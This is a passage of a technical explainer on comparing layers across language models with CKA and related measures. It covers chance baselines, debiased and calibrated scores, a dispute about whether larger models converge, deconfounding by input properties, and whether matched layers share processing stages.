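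$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,K\;\mathrm{tr}\,L}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,K\;\mathrm{tr}\,L}{n(n-1)}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,K\;\mathrm{tr}\,L}{n-1}$$

Dividing by the norms of $K$ and $L$ gives the formula, because $\mathrm{tr}\,K/\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the square root of the participation ratio.

The formula can be checked by hand on the earlier example with four prompts. Suppose both layers have only the topic feature, with the values $(1,1,-1,-1)$. Both participation ratios are 1, so the formula gives a mean CKA of $1/3$. Four prompts have 24 possible orders. In 8 of them, the two cooking prompts in one model are paired with two prompts that share a topic in the other, and CKA is 1. In the other 16, they are paired with one prompt from each topic, and CKA is 0. The mean is therefore $8/24$, which matches the formula. These identical layers have a CKA of 1 when the prompts are paired correctly, but so do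 a third of all random pairings, so four prompts are too few to show that the layers are related.

Adding features to the second layer raises the baseline. The next table compares layer X, which has only the topic feature, with layers that have one, two or three features of equal strength. The second feature separates questions from statements, and the third has the values $(1,-1,-1,1)$.

| Features in the other layer | Participation ratio | CKA with layer X | Average CKA after shuffling |
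|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Topic and form | 2 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Topic, form and the third feature | 3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

In the last row, all four prompts are equally far apart in the second layer. Reordering them leaves those distances unchanged, so the score is 0.58 however the prompts are paired, even though it looks like moderate similarity.

Gröger and colleagues prove that if two layers share a fixed part of their variance, spread evenly over all coordinates, CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider and the number of inputs stays the same. This happens even if the shared part is small. With random data in so many dimensions, all inputs are nearly the same distance from one another in both layers.

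Gröger and colleagues call this the width confounder, but the formula contains the participation ratio, not the width. Wider models often use more directions, but a layer with 4,000 coordinates and one dominant direction still has a baseline close to $1/(n-1)$. Among vision models of the same families, they found a correlation of 0.88 between width and the chance threshold. *From Plato to Aristotle* tested width separately by reducing every model to 128 principal components. This changed the trend of baseline-subtracted CKA with model size by 0.00 in the middle layers and −0.07 in the last layer.

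### How chance can move a best match

The baseline is the product of a row factor and a column factor, so bright rows and columns appear by chance. If the two models were unrelated, the average heatmap would have the same best match in every row, the layer of B with the highest participation ratio.

Suppose a layer of A has a participation ratio of 20, and layers P and Q of B have ratios of 20 and 180.

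| Number of prompts | Baseline with P | Baseline with Q |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1,024 | 0.020 | 0.059 |

Suppose the observed scores at 200 prompts are 0.34 for P and 0.36 for Q. Q appears as the best match only because its many dimensions raise its baseline. P exceeds its baseline by 0.24, while Q exceeds its own by only 0.06.

More prompts reduce the problem, though less than the table suggests, because it keeps the participation ratios fixed. A ratio measured on $n$ prompts cannot exceed $n-1$, and it usually grows as prompts are added. For independent prompts with vectors of similar length, the reciprocals roughly add:

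$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_n}\approx\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_\infty}+\frac{1}{n}$$

By this rule, a layer with a ratio of 180 at 200 prompts would have a ratio of about 650 at 1,024 prompts. The baseline with Q would then fall from 0.30 to about 0.12 rather than to 0.059.

The average scores of 0.03 to 0.05 that Kotama and colleagues found between RWKV and Pythia are low enough for chance to matter. With 1,000 prompts, two unrelated layers with participation ratios of 40 would score 0.04. But chance alone would favour a single Pythia layer, whereas RWKV's best matches clustered at both the first and last Pythia layers.

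Random pairing can even produce a coarse diagonal. Suppose that in both models, the participation ratio is 20 in the first half of the layers and 180 in the second half. With 200 prompts, the baseline is 0.10 between the early halves, 0.90 between the late halves and 0.30 between an early and a late half. Cells that compare corresponding halves therefore average 0.50, and the rest average 0.30. A test that compares the mean near the diagonal with the mean elsewhere could detect this difference even if the models were unrelated.

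If the prompts were paired at random, the expected mutual *k*-NN overlap would be $k/(n-1)$ in every cell, whatever the layers, so this baseline cannot explain the diagonals that Wolfram and Schein found. Raw CKA would need a correction before the same diagonal test could be applied to it.

### Debiased CKA

Part of the baseline comes from the diagonals of the two Gram matrices, where each prompt meets itself. These entries are never negative, and a shuffle moves them only to other places on the diagonal, so they always add to the score. Debiased CKA leaves them out. It sets the diagonal to zero and centres the remaining entries again:

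$$K^{u}_{ab}=K_{ab}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l\ne a}K_{al}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l\ne b}K_{lb}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{l\ne l'}K_{ll'}\qquad(a\ne b)$$

After this step, every row again sums to zero. Debiased CKA is the cosine of the angle between the new tables $K^u$ and $L^u$, just as ordinary CKA is for $K$ and $L$.

Its relation to the baseline is simple when all centred prompt vectors within a layer have the same length. If $b_{AB}$ is the baseline for the two layers, and $b_{AA}$ and $b_{BB}$ are the baselines for each layer with a shuffled copy of itself, then

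$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{deb}}=\frac{\mathrm{CKA}-b_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-b_{AA})(1-b_{BB})}}$$

Debiasing subtracts the baseline and then rescales so that two identical layers still score 1. It changes the scores of layers P and Q from 0.34 and 0.36 to 0.27 and 0.20, so P becomes the best match.

The rescaling can matter as much as the subtraction. If Q had scored 0.40, it would have exceeded its baseline by 0.10, compared with 0.24 for P. Debiased CKA would be 0.34 for Q and 0.27 for P, so Q would rank higher under debiased CKA and P would rank higher under subtraction alone. Subtraction alone understates the similarity of layers with many dimensions. An exact copy of Q compared with Q has a CKA of 1 and a baseline of 0.90, which leaves only 0.10 after subtraction. Debiased CKA is therefore the better correction for choosing the best cell in a row.

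*From Plato to Aristotle* proves that debiased CKA averages exactly zero over all shuffles. Its mean square is $2/(n(n-3))$, which depends only on the number of prompts, $n$. The standard deviation under random pairing is therefore 0.0071 with 200 prompts, 0.0014 with 1,024, and 0.00014 with the 10,000 used in the informal test of six small models.

Individual chance scores can be large even though their mean is zero. In the four-prompt example with only the topic feature, debiased CKA is 1 in 8 of the 24 shuffles and −0.5 in the other 16. Negative values are normal for this measure and have no special meaning. The score is undefined if a layer places all prompts equally far apart, because the new table then contains only zeros and there is no angle to compute.

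Debiasing also does not remove the influence of large components. In the 1,000-prompt example, where one shared direction dominates both layers, the baseline is only 0.004, so debiased CKA is still 0.99. Layers in blocks caused by massive activations also have unusually low baselines, so those blocks would remain after debiasing.

### Why the highest score needs its own calibration

Many studies summarise a heatmap by its brightest cell. Even if every cell had the same baseline, the brightest of a thousand would lie above it by chance. For scores that vary by similar amounts, Gröger and colleagues bound the average excess by a multiple of $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of cells. Heatmaps of deeper models have more cells, so their highest score can rise without any change in similarity.

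In a demonstration with pairs of artificial models whose layers contained independent random numbers, the highest CKA rose as the number of layers per model increased from 2 to 128. Correcting each cell separately did not stop the rise, because the highest value still came from the cell with the largest remaining error.

The solution is to repeat the selection inside every shuffle. After each reordering of B's prompts, one recomputes the entire heatmap and records its highest score. The real maximum is then compared with the shuffled maxima, which had the same number of chances to be lucky. With 200 shuffles and a 5% significance level, the threshold $\tau$ is the 191st smallest of the 201 maxima, including the real one. Gröger and colleagues then rescale the real maximum $s$ as

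$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A perfect score stays at 1, and any score at or below the threshold becomes 0. The same procedure works for the maximum of a single row if each shuffle records that row's maximum instead. In the artificial models, it removed the effect of depth.

In real models, the number of cells affects the shuffled maximum much less than the differences between the cells' baselines do. *From Plato to Aristotle* computed heatmaps for 136 pairs of a vision model and a language model, with almost 600 cells per pair on average. The mean of the shuffled maxima was only 0.00006 above the highest baseline of any single cell. With 1,024 inputs, a cell's chance score varies by about 0.001 around its baseline, while baselines differ between cells by several hundredths, so the cell with the highest baseline has the highest score in almost every shuffle.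 This effect could not appear in the artificial models because all their layers had the same baseline.

As a result, the threshold for the whole heatmap can be far too strict for the highest-scoring cell. In these 136 pairs, it was on average 0.040 higher than that cell's own threshold.

### A dispute about larger models

This detail is central to a disagreement about whether more capable models become more alike. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the representations of different models converge as the models improve, even between image models and text models. Gröger and colleagues tested it again with calibrated scores. They compared 17 vision models with 12 language models, or 204 pairs of models, on 1,024 images and their captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they took the highest score over all layers.

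Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For mutual *k*-NN overlap with 10 neighbours, the correlation barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. The paper concludes that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, and that most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry came from width and depth.

*From Plato to Aristotle* replies that calibrating a maximum can itself remove such a trend. Between the smallest and largest BLOOMZ language models, the highest CKA with the vision models rose from 0.336 to 0.384, but the threshold also rose, from 0.135 to 0.184. Calibration therefore removed the whole gain, although the threshold rose mostly because of layers other than the best-matching ones.

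The paper measured the trend in four families of language models. For each vision model, it computed the rank correlation between language model size and the score, then averaged the correlations over the vision models. A trend of 1 means the score always rises with size, and −1 means it always falls.

| Language models | Highest score, raw | Highest score, calibrated | Middle layers, calibrated | Last layers, calibrated |
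|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, five sizes | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1, three sizes | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA, three sizes | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia, seven sizes | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

In all four families, the threshold closely followed the heatmap's highest baseline, which is predictable from the participation ratios of the separate models. For LLaMA-1, the threshold rose by 0.033 from the smallest to the largest model and the raw maximum by only 0.014, so the calibrated trend reversed. Pythia's trend did not reverse because its raw scores rose faster than its threshold. When the researchers chose the layers in advance, from the middle or the end of both models, the trend stayed positive in every family.

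The evidence for the reversals is limited. With only three sizes, no trend can have a one-sided p-value below 1/6. The researchers had planned a confirmatory test only for the Pythia family. They predicted that the trend would disappear there, but it did not. Still, the paper shows that calibrating a maximum can change the conclusion, so whether overall geometry converges remains open.

Debiased CKA should have helped settle the disagreement, since its baseline is zero in every cell, but the two groups also report different results for it, and nobody has explained why. Gröger and colleagues report that its correlation with capability fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. *From Plato to Aristotle* used the same estimator on a different selection of 187 pairs and found almost no change, from 0.37 to 0.36.

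Preprocessing can reverse a trend even when the layers are fixed. For the middle layers of BLOOMZ, *From Plato to Aristotle* found a trend of 0.70 after clipping extreme activations and scaling each vector to length 1. With scaling alone, the trend was −1.00. The trend in mutual *k*-NN overlap also reversed, from 0.84 to −0.92. Both calculations had already subtracted the average of the shuffled scores, so correcting for chance does not determine how to treat extreme values.

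The highest score and the highest baseline can be far apart in the heatmaps. In 112 of the 136 pairs, the highest score was at a relative depth of 0.9 or more, but for four of the five BLOOMZ models, the highest baseline was in the first two layers of the language model. In LLaMA-1, the highest baselines were at relative depths of 0.80 to 0.88, in the same region as the highest scores. Calibrating every cell before taking the maximum therefore preserved the trend for BLOOMZ (0.80) but not for LLaMA-1 (−0.88).

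These comparisons all pair a vision model with a language model, so they do not show where two language models match best. But the participation ratios are calculated for each model separately. The first layers of the larger BLOOMZ models had ratios of about 245 on these captions. Two unrelated language-model layers with that ratio would have a CKA of 0.24 by chance, even with 1,024 prompts.

### What a significant score says about a layer match

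A shuffle tests whether two layers are related at all, and models that read the same inputs pass easily. In the study by Gröger and colleagues, all 204 pairs were significant at the 5% level, most of them with the smallest p-value that 500 shuffles allow, even though one model saw images and the other saw captions. Two language models that read identical prompts have much more in common, so most cells of their heatmap may pass, including those that pair an early layer with a late one. Prompt length or topic alone can be enough for a cell to pass, unless one shuffles only within groups of similar prompts.

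Passing the test therefore does not identify the corresponding layer. In the invented heatmap used earlier to compare matching rules, layer A3 scored 0.86 with B4 and 0.85 with B5. If both baselines were 0.05, both scores would be far above every shuffled score and have the same p-value. Calibrating the row's maximum would show only that A3 is related to at least one layer of B.

The choice between B4 and B5 depends on how much their CKA scores with A3 differ when both layers are related to A3. To estimate this, one has to resample the prompts with their true pairing intact. Comparing the two cells within each shuffle only shows how much the scores would differ if neither layer were related to A3.

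## Do matched layers share a processing stage, or only the statistics of the prompts?

Two layers can have a high CKA because both models are at the same stage of processing, such as assembling words from their pieces or choosing the next token. They can also have a high CKA because both layers place prompts of similar length or topic near each other. Almost any network that processes the prompts could pick up their length or topic, so this kind of match is weak evidence of what the layers do. Shuffling all the prompts can't distinguish the two explanations, because it destroys every kind of agreement.

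### What each explanation predicts

Suppose that every layer of both models reflects one fixed property of the prompts, such as length, to a varying degree. Let $Z$ be the centred Gram matrix of that property, $\alpha_i$ the CKA between $Z$ and layer $i$ of model A, and $\beta_j$ the CKA between $Z$ and layer $j$ of model B. Each layer's Gram matrix is then a multiple of $Z$ plus a remainder. If the remainders of the two models are unrelated, only the multiples of $Z$ contribute to the numerator of CKA, and

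$$\mathrm{CKA}(i,j)=\alpha_i\,\beta_j$$

Every row of this heatmap has the same best match, the layer of B with the largest $\beta_j$. The heatmap shows stripes, much like the random-pairing baseline.

Like that baseline, a single property can produce a coarse diagonal in the averages. If, in both models, early-half layers have a CKA of 0.9 with the property and late-half layers have 0.3, cells that pair early layers with early or late with late average 0.45, and the other cells average 0.27, even though every layer of A best matches an early layer of B. But one fixed property cannot make the best-matching layer in B move steadily deeper as the layer in A does, which is the pattern on web text in Wolfram and Schein's comparisons.

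Several surface properties can produce such a movement if they take turns. Suppose that three unrelated properties, such as the last word, the length and the topic, dominate the early, middle and late layers of both models. With unrelated properties, the products simply add up. If a layer has a CKA of 0.9 with the property that dominates it, 0.3 with a neighbouring one and 0.1 with the one at the far end, the heatmap is:

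| | Early layer of B | Middle layer of B | Late layer of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer of A | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Middle layer of A | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Late layer of A | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.91 |

The heatmap has a clear diagonal, and each match between layers depends on a property that a few lines of code could compute from the text.

Surface properties vary in strength with depth. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear classifiers to recover each input token from its activations in Llama, Gemma and several models built for text search. Recovery was easy in the first layers, hardest around the middle, somewhat easier after that, and harder again near the output.

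The two explanations therefore overlap. Wolfram and Schein consider whether a match might rest on a superficial property in the case of the article about ice climbing, whose shared neighbours in the earlier pair of layers often mentioned Twitter. They argue that even if every match were superficial, one would still have to explain why separately trained models focus on the same property at corresponding depths. Models that focus on surface properties in the same order process text similarly in that respect, though this is a weaker finding than a shared processing stage.

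### What happens when the prompts change?

If a match between layers depends on one property of the prompts, it should disappear when the prompts no longer vary in that property, or when the models are given prompts that don't share it. Wolfram and Schein ran several relevant experiments, all using nearest neighbours instead of CKA.

The random strings of 100 characters have no topic or grammar and all have the same length. Many nearest neighbours were still the same across models, but the heatmaps had no diagonal. Early and late layers all resembled one another because they grouped the strings by their last few characters. The middle layers of different models were dissimilar. The product rule predicts this pattern for a single property that is strong at both ends of each model and weak in the middle. Similarity between models can therefore come entirely from a trivial property, and the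 heatmap's pattern can reveal this.

They also gave English passages from books to one model and the German translations to another. The scores were lower than with a single language, but a weak diagonal remained, and middle layers were more similar to each other than to early or late ones. Few words are the same in both languages, so word overlap cannot explain much of this agreement. Other surface properties could still explain some of it, because names and numbers stay the same in translation and long passages usually have long translations. Even so, this is the best evidence among these experiments that matched layers share something closer to meaning.

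The last comparison used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. On web text, the heatmap comparing the two versions had a strong diagonal at all depths. On prompts from an instruction-following test, their late layers were much less similar. Both versions received the same prompts, so anything the layers merely inherit from the prompts should have been the same in both. The late layers must have differed in how they processed the instructions. Wolfram and Schein suggest that instruction tuning mainly changes functions located late in the network, but add that Google may have trained only the later layers.

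The same result shows that conclusions about layer similarity can depend on the choice of prompts. Someone who compared the two versions only on web text would have concluded that their late layers were interchangeable.

### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Instead of changing the prompts, one can try to remove their influence from the calculation. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, proposed a simple way to do this. Let $K^0$ be the Gram matrix of the inputs themselves, which for images comes directly from the pixels. The method finds the multiple of $K^0$ that best fits a layer's Gram matrix $K$ and keeps only the remainder:

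$$w=\frac{\sum_{a,b}K^0_{ab}K_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b}(K^0_{ab})^2},\qquad dK=K-w\,K^0$$

The same step turns $L$ into $dL$. Unlike Gram matrices, these remainders can have negative eigenvalues, so the method sets any negative eigenvalues to zero. Deconfounded CKA is the ordinary CKA of the two resulting matrices. Like ordinary CKA, it does not change when the representations are rotated or rescaled.

If we leave out the step with the eigenvalues and centre all the matrices, the result depends on only three numbers. Let $s$ be the CKA between the two layers, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the CKA of each layer with the inputs. Then

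$$\mathrm{CKA}(dK,dL)=\frac{s-\alpha\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha^2)(1-\beta^2)}}$$

Statisticians use this formula for partial correlation. The numerator is zero when $s=\alpha\beta$, the score expected from a single shared property. If two layers have a CKA of 0.6 with each other and each has a CKA of 0.3 with the inputs, the corrected score is 0.56. If each instead has a CKA of 0.7 with the inputs, the corrected score falls to 0.22.

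Cui and colleagues showed the problem in ResNet-18, an image network. They made two random networks by adding large random numbers to every weight of a trained one. On 20 small photographs, the first layers of these two had a CKA of 0.99. The CKA between the trained network and a copy fine-tuned on similar photographs was only 0.95, although they should have had much more in common. After the correction, CKA fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. With only 20 images, chance may account for much of the 0.43.

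In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They counted how many of the 50 pairs scored clearly above pairs of random networks, which they made either by adding noise to the weights or by permuting them.

| Block of the network | CKA, against noisy / permuted networks | Deconfounded CKA, against noisy / permuted networks |
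|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 3 | 0% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 4 | 0% / 28% | 100% / 100% |
| 5 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 4% |
| 8 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The correction helped in the early blocks but hardly at all in the deeper half. Cui and colleagues give two possible reasons. The influence of the inputs may no longer be a simple multiple of $K^0$ after many nonlinear layers, or the deep layers of the two kinds of network may really differ because the image classes differ.

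In five networks that differed only in their starting weights, each layer's best match was the corresponding layer in the other networks, both before and after the correction. The correction barely improved predictions of how accurately such networks classify distorted images. The rank correlation between similarity and accuracy rose from 0.139 to 0.145.

Cui and colleagues also tested one language model, XLM-RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian sentences. They expected fine-tuning to change the model more for languages less similar to English. The rank correlation between language similarity and representation similarity was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with the corrected version. The difference is large, but the test included only four languages.

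### What is the input similarity of two texts?

For images, the obvious input similarity matrix compares pixels, but for text there are several options. One can count the words two prompts share, compare their lengths, or record whether they end in the same token. The regression can include several of these matrices, each with its own weight.

Word overlap between prompts is an important possible cause of matching layers because it affects representations deep into the network. Rizwan and colleagues built triplets of a sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reused most of the sentence's words but changed its meaning. They checked whether the sentence and its paraphrase were the closest pair. In ordinary language models, the closest pair often included the distractor instead at every depth, though less often in later layers. Even models trained to recognise similar meanings performed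 poorly when the distractor changed only an attribute or a relation, such as the colour of an object or who did what to whom.

The effect of length can depend on the similarity score. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* uses activations from CodeLlama-7B to compare versions of 164 programming problems written in different programming languages. Differences in length explained 72% of the variation in cosine similarity but only 13% of the variation in CKA, and the effect ran in the opposite direction for CKA. Its sign and size therefore have to be measured for the score in use.

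The model's embedding layer seems a natural substitute for pixels, but the result depends on how one reduces a prompt to a vector. The embedding at the last position reflects only the last token, so if all prompts end in the same token, the centred input matrix is zero and there is nothing to subtract. Averaging the embeddings over all tokens gives a measure of similarity close to word overlap, except that related words such as "oven" and "stove" count as partly the same.

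A dedicated sentence-embedding model captures too much for this purpose. Its vectors already represent much of what a language model computes from the text, so subtracting their similarities would remove the shared processing we want to detect.

Even subtracting plain word overlap can remove real structure. Suppose that in the four-prompt example both layers have only the topic feature, which separates cooking from football, and that prompts on the same topic also share words. The input matrix is then a multiple of each layer's Gram matrix, so subtracting it leaves nothing, whether the models recognised the topic from its meaning or merely counted words.

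The method works as intended when the unwanted property is separate from the other features. Suppose both layers distinguish questions from statements, perhaps because of the question mark. Layer A also has the topic feature, and layer B has the unrelated third feature instead. Their CKA is 0.5, and subtracting the similarity in form brings it to 0. If both layers had the topic feature, the corrected score would be 1.

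A match between layers is stronger evidence of shared processing if it remains after subtracting the effects of word overlap and prompt length, but layers whose match disappears may still share processing.

Cui and colleagues also tried subtracting the previous layer's Gram matrix instead of the inputs'. This raised detection against permuted networks from 4% to 78% in the fifth block, but lowered detection against noisy networks from 100% to 42% in the fourth. They warn that this subtraction discards information from all earlier layers. In a language model, the residual stream carries most of one layer's activations into the next, so the remainder would mainly reflect the latest block's changes. Two layers could match in these changes while holding quite different information overall, or the reverse.

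### Shuffling only within groups

A restricted shuffle needs no regression. It reorders model B's prompts only within groups that have the same topic, similar length or the same last token. If the groups are defined by topic and length, for example, a long cooking prompt is still paired with a long cooking prompt. If the true pairing scores no higher than these shuffles, the layers show no agreement beyond what the grouping properties explain.

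The four-prompt example has four such shuffles within topic: leave every prompt in place, swap the two cooking prompts, swap the two football prompts, or swap both pairs. The table shows the results for two identical layers.

| Features in both layers | CKA | Average after a full shuffle | Average after a shuffle within topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Topic and form | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

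When the layers have only the topic feature, CKA stays at 1 in all four restricted shuffles. The full shuffle would suggest a strong relation between the layers, but the restricted one shows no evidence of a relation beyond topic. When the layers also separate questions from statements, swapping one pair lowers CKA to 0.5, so the true pairing's score of 1 is above the average of 0.75. Four prompts are too few for a significant result, because swapping both pairs also gives a score of 1.

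Dividing 1,000 prompts by 20 topics and five length bands would give 100 groups of about ten. Finer groups control topic and length more tightly but leave fewer prompts to shuffle within each group, and a prompt alone in its group cannot move. Any remaining variation within a group, such as differences in length within a band, can still produce a match.

To learn which layers correspond, one has to apply the same restricted shuffles to the whole heatmap. Subtracting the average shuffled score from each cell then gives a second heatmap, which shows agreement beyond topic and length. Subtraction penalizes layers with many dimensions, as it does with the ordinary baseline, but a diagonal that remains would be hard to attribute to topic or length. If the diagonal turns into stripes or vanishes, topic and length probably produced it.

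### What do untrained models share?

Copies of the same two models with random weights have learned nothing, so any similarity between them on the same prompts must come from the inputs and the models' design. This similarity can be high. Usama and Chang's untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, higher than that of the trained ones.

The result shows that a CKA of 0.8 or 0.9 is not, by itself, a sign of learned processing. Some of the similarity between trained models may still have another source, because training can replace similarity due to the inputs with similarity due to something else. For the same reason, subtracting 0.864 from the CKA of two trained models wouldn't give the learned part.

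The whole heatmap of the untrained pair is more informative than its average. In a very wide network with random weights, the effects of individual weights largely average out, so each layer's Gram matrix is nearly a fixed function of the input's Gram matrix. Two such networks of the same design would have almost the same Gram matrix at each depth. If these matrices change from layer to layer, the heatmap could show a diagonal without any training. A diagonal that appears only after training is therefore much better evidence for a shared learned process than a high score is.

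### Finding the stages without a heatmap

A shared stage should also be visible in each model separately. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, looked for stages by deleting single layers or swapping neighbouring ones in GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy after most of these changes, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic.

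Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements and proposed four stages:

| Proposed stage | What the model does | Signs in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention stays close to the current token, and deleting layers does great harm |
| Feature engineering | Builds up features from the context | Classifiers find more information, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
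| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | The intermediate prediction approaches the final one, and neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features that no longer help | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

They call the evidence tentative and the boundaries fuzzy, and they note that several stages can overlap.

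These signs can help check whether layers matched in a heatmap share a processing stage. If layer 12 of one model matches layer 16 of another, both layers should attend equally far back and be equally close to their model's final predictions. But agreement is weak evidence if the stages lie at the same relative depth in both models, because any two curves that rise with depth would then agree. The test is stricter for models whose stages lie at different relative depths.

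Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, identified such models. They took words that a model normally reads as one token, such as "table", and fed them in as two pieces. They then copied one component's output from a run where the model had rebuilt the word into a run where it had failed. In Llama-2-7B, copying the attention output of the second block closed 53% of the gap between the two runs. Similar copying between ordinary two-word phrases closed only about 6%, so the effect is mostly specific to assembling words.

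Across twelve models from eight families, this assembly of words took place in the first 6% to 30% of the layers. The number of layers it took depended on how a model represents token order, not its size. It took one to five layers in models with rotary position encodings, which most recent models use, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position. Suppose two 32-layer models, one of each kind, finish assembling words at layers 3 and 8. A match that reflects this stage should pair layer 3 of the first model with layer 8 of the second, while matching by relative depth would pair layer 3 with layer 3.

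Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, come closest to a full test of this kind. They measured the intrinsic dimension of each layer in five 32-layer models from different families. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions needed to describe how the prompts vary locally. It was in the tens, far below the models' width of 4,096, and peaked in the middle layers. The peak ran roughly from layer 6 or 7 to layer 20 in four of the models, and from about layer 17 to layer 23 in Meta's OPT.

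From around the start of the peak, classifiers trained on each layer became worse at recovering a sentence's length and the words in it. Their accuracy at detecting swapped words, reversed clauses and out-of-place words reached or approached its maximum within the peak. The peak was much lower when the researchers shuffled the words of the texts, and untrained models had no peak. All the prompts were 20 words long, so differences in word count cannot explain the peak.

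The layers within the peaks were also the ones that resembled each other across models. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues compared layers mainly with information imbalance, which finds each prompt's nearest neighbour in one layer and measures how near that neighbour is in the other. Linear CKA gave broadly the same results. OPT's peak was deeper than the other models' peaks, and so were the layers that resembled theirs, as we would expect if the models share a processing stage. OPT is also the only one of the five without rotary position encodings. Its deeper peak fits Busigin and Pinter's finding that models without these encodings assemble words later, though one model cannot establish the link.

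The result is stronger evidence that broad regions match than that individual layers do, and some layers outside the peaks were also similar. The result also depended on the similarity measure. Nearest-neighbour overlap showed no interpretable pattern here, although Wolfram and Schein found their diagonals with a closely related measure.

Changing a model's weights tests more directly whether a group of layers matters for a task. Lee and colleagues compared base models with versions trained for reasoning. They used CKA to measure how similar the layers within each model are to one another, then found the layers whose similarities to the others had changed most. Copying those layers from the reasoning model into an instruction-tuned model of the same design raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points on one set of mathematics problems and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two harder ones. Copying the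 same number of layers from entirely different positions lowered accuracy on average.

The input texts affected which layers the method found. With one of the two harder problem sets, the chosen layers overlapped the original choice in only two of six models, and with the other set they didn't overlap in any. These layers also worked less well, even on the problems used to choose them. Wikipedia text and random words also generally led to smaller gains. A CKA pattern can point to layers that matter for a task, but only with suitable prompts. Copying weights in this way requires two models of the same design, so it can't test a match between a 32-layer and a 42-layer model.

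### Similarity before and after the answer becomes decodable

Usama and Chang asked whether similar activations mean similar reasoning. They split each model at the layer where the correctness of its answer first becomes decodable. Their main evidence is that CKA between models fell from 0.875 before that layer to 0.274 after it. The gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs. All activations came from the last token of the problem, so "before" and "after" refer to depth in the network, not to time during the answer.

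Usama and Chang conclude that the models share how they encode a problem but not how they reason about it. Other results in the study support this. Models were more similar on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), and more similar when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). Mathematics was an exception, with scores of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The researchers suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike.

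Shared input statistics explain the high similarity before the split at least as well as a shared stage does, since untrained models have almost the same average similarity. The split is also hard to interpret. The problems came from four benchmarks, and if a model does better on some benchmarks than on others, a classifier could beat chance by recognising the benchmark. The layer where this becomes possible may not be the layer where the model determines its answer. When Usama and Chang removed the directions that best predicted correctness, only 1.5% of answers changed in one test and 5.5% in a larger one. Correctness could be predicted from these layers, but the models made little use of those directions.

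The low similarity after the split does not prove that the models reason differently, either. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two features of its input without error, one easy to compute and one hard. In the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. Comparisons such as CKA, which give more weight to high-variance features, therefore mostly reflect the easy one.

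In further experiments, networks trained on several hard tasks were less similar to each other than to networks trained only on easier tasks with the same inputs. A similarity ranking would therefore have placed networks that do different things closer together than networks that do the same thing. One reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, and no rotation or other linear map converts one into another. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, gives the example of deciding whether a sum is odd or even.

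Theoretical work reaches a similar conclusion. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that many sets of weights can compute the same function in a deep linear network. The similarities between the inputs' representations can differ freely among these solutions unless further constraints single one out. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that symmetries in the inputs can have the same effect in nonlinear networks. The late layers that Usama and Chang compared could therefore carry out the same steps using different representations, despite their CKA of 0.274.

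## Do CKA matches show which layers can be mapped onto each other?

Researchers often look for corresponding layers because they want to move a tool from one model to another, such as a probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Reusing a probe on a second model requires a map from the second model's activations to the first's. CKA scores how similarly two layers arrange the prompts, but it does not provide this map. The score can also differ greatly from how well one layer's activations predict the other's.

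### How a map differs from a similarity score

Suppose we predict layer Y from layer X by linear regression. With the same eigenvectors and eigenvalues as in the third form of CKA, the best linear map recovers this share of Y's variance:

$$R^2_{X\to Y}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sum_j\mu_j}$$

The sum over $i$ includes every pattern in X with an eigenvalue above zero. CKA weights each overlap by the eigenvalues from both layers, but this sum uses only the predicted layer's eigenvalue, because a map can amplify a low-variance direction of X by any factor.

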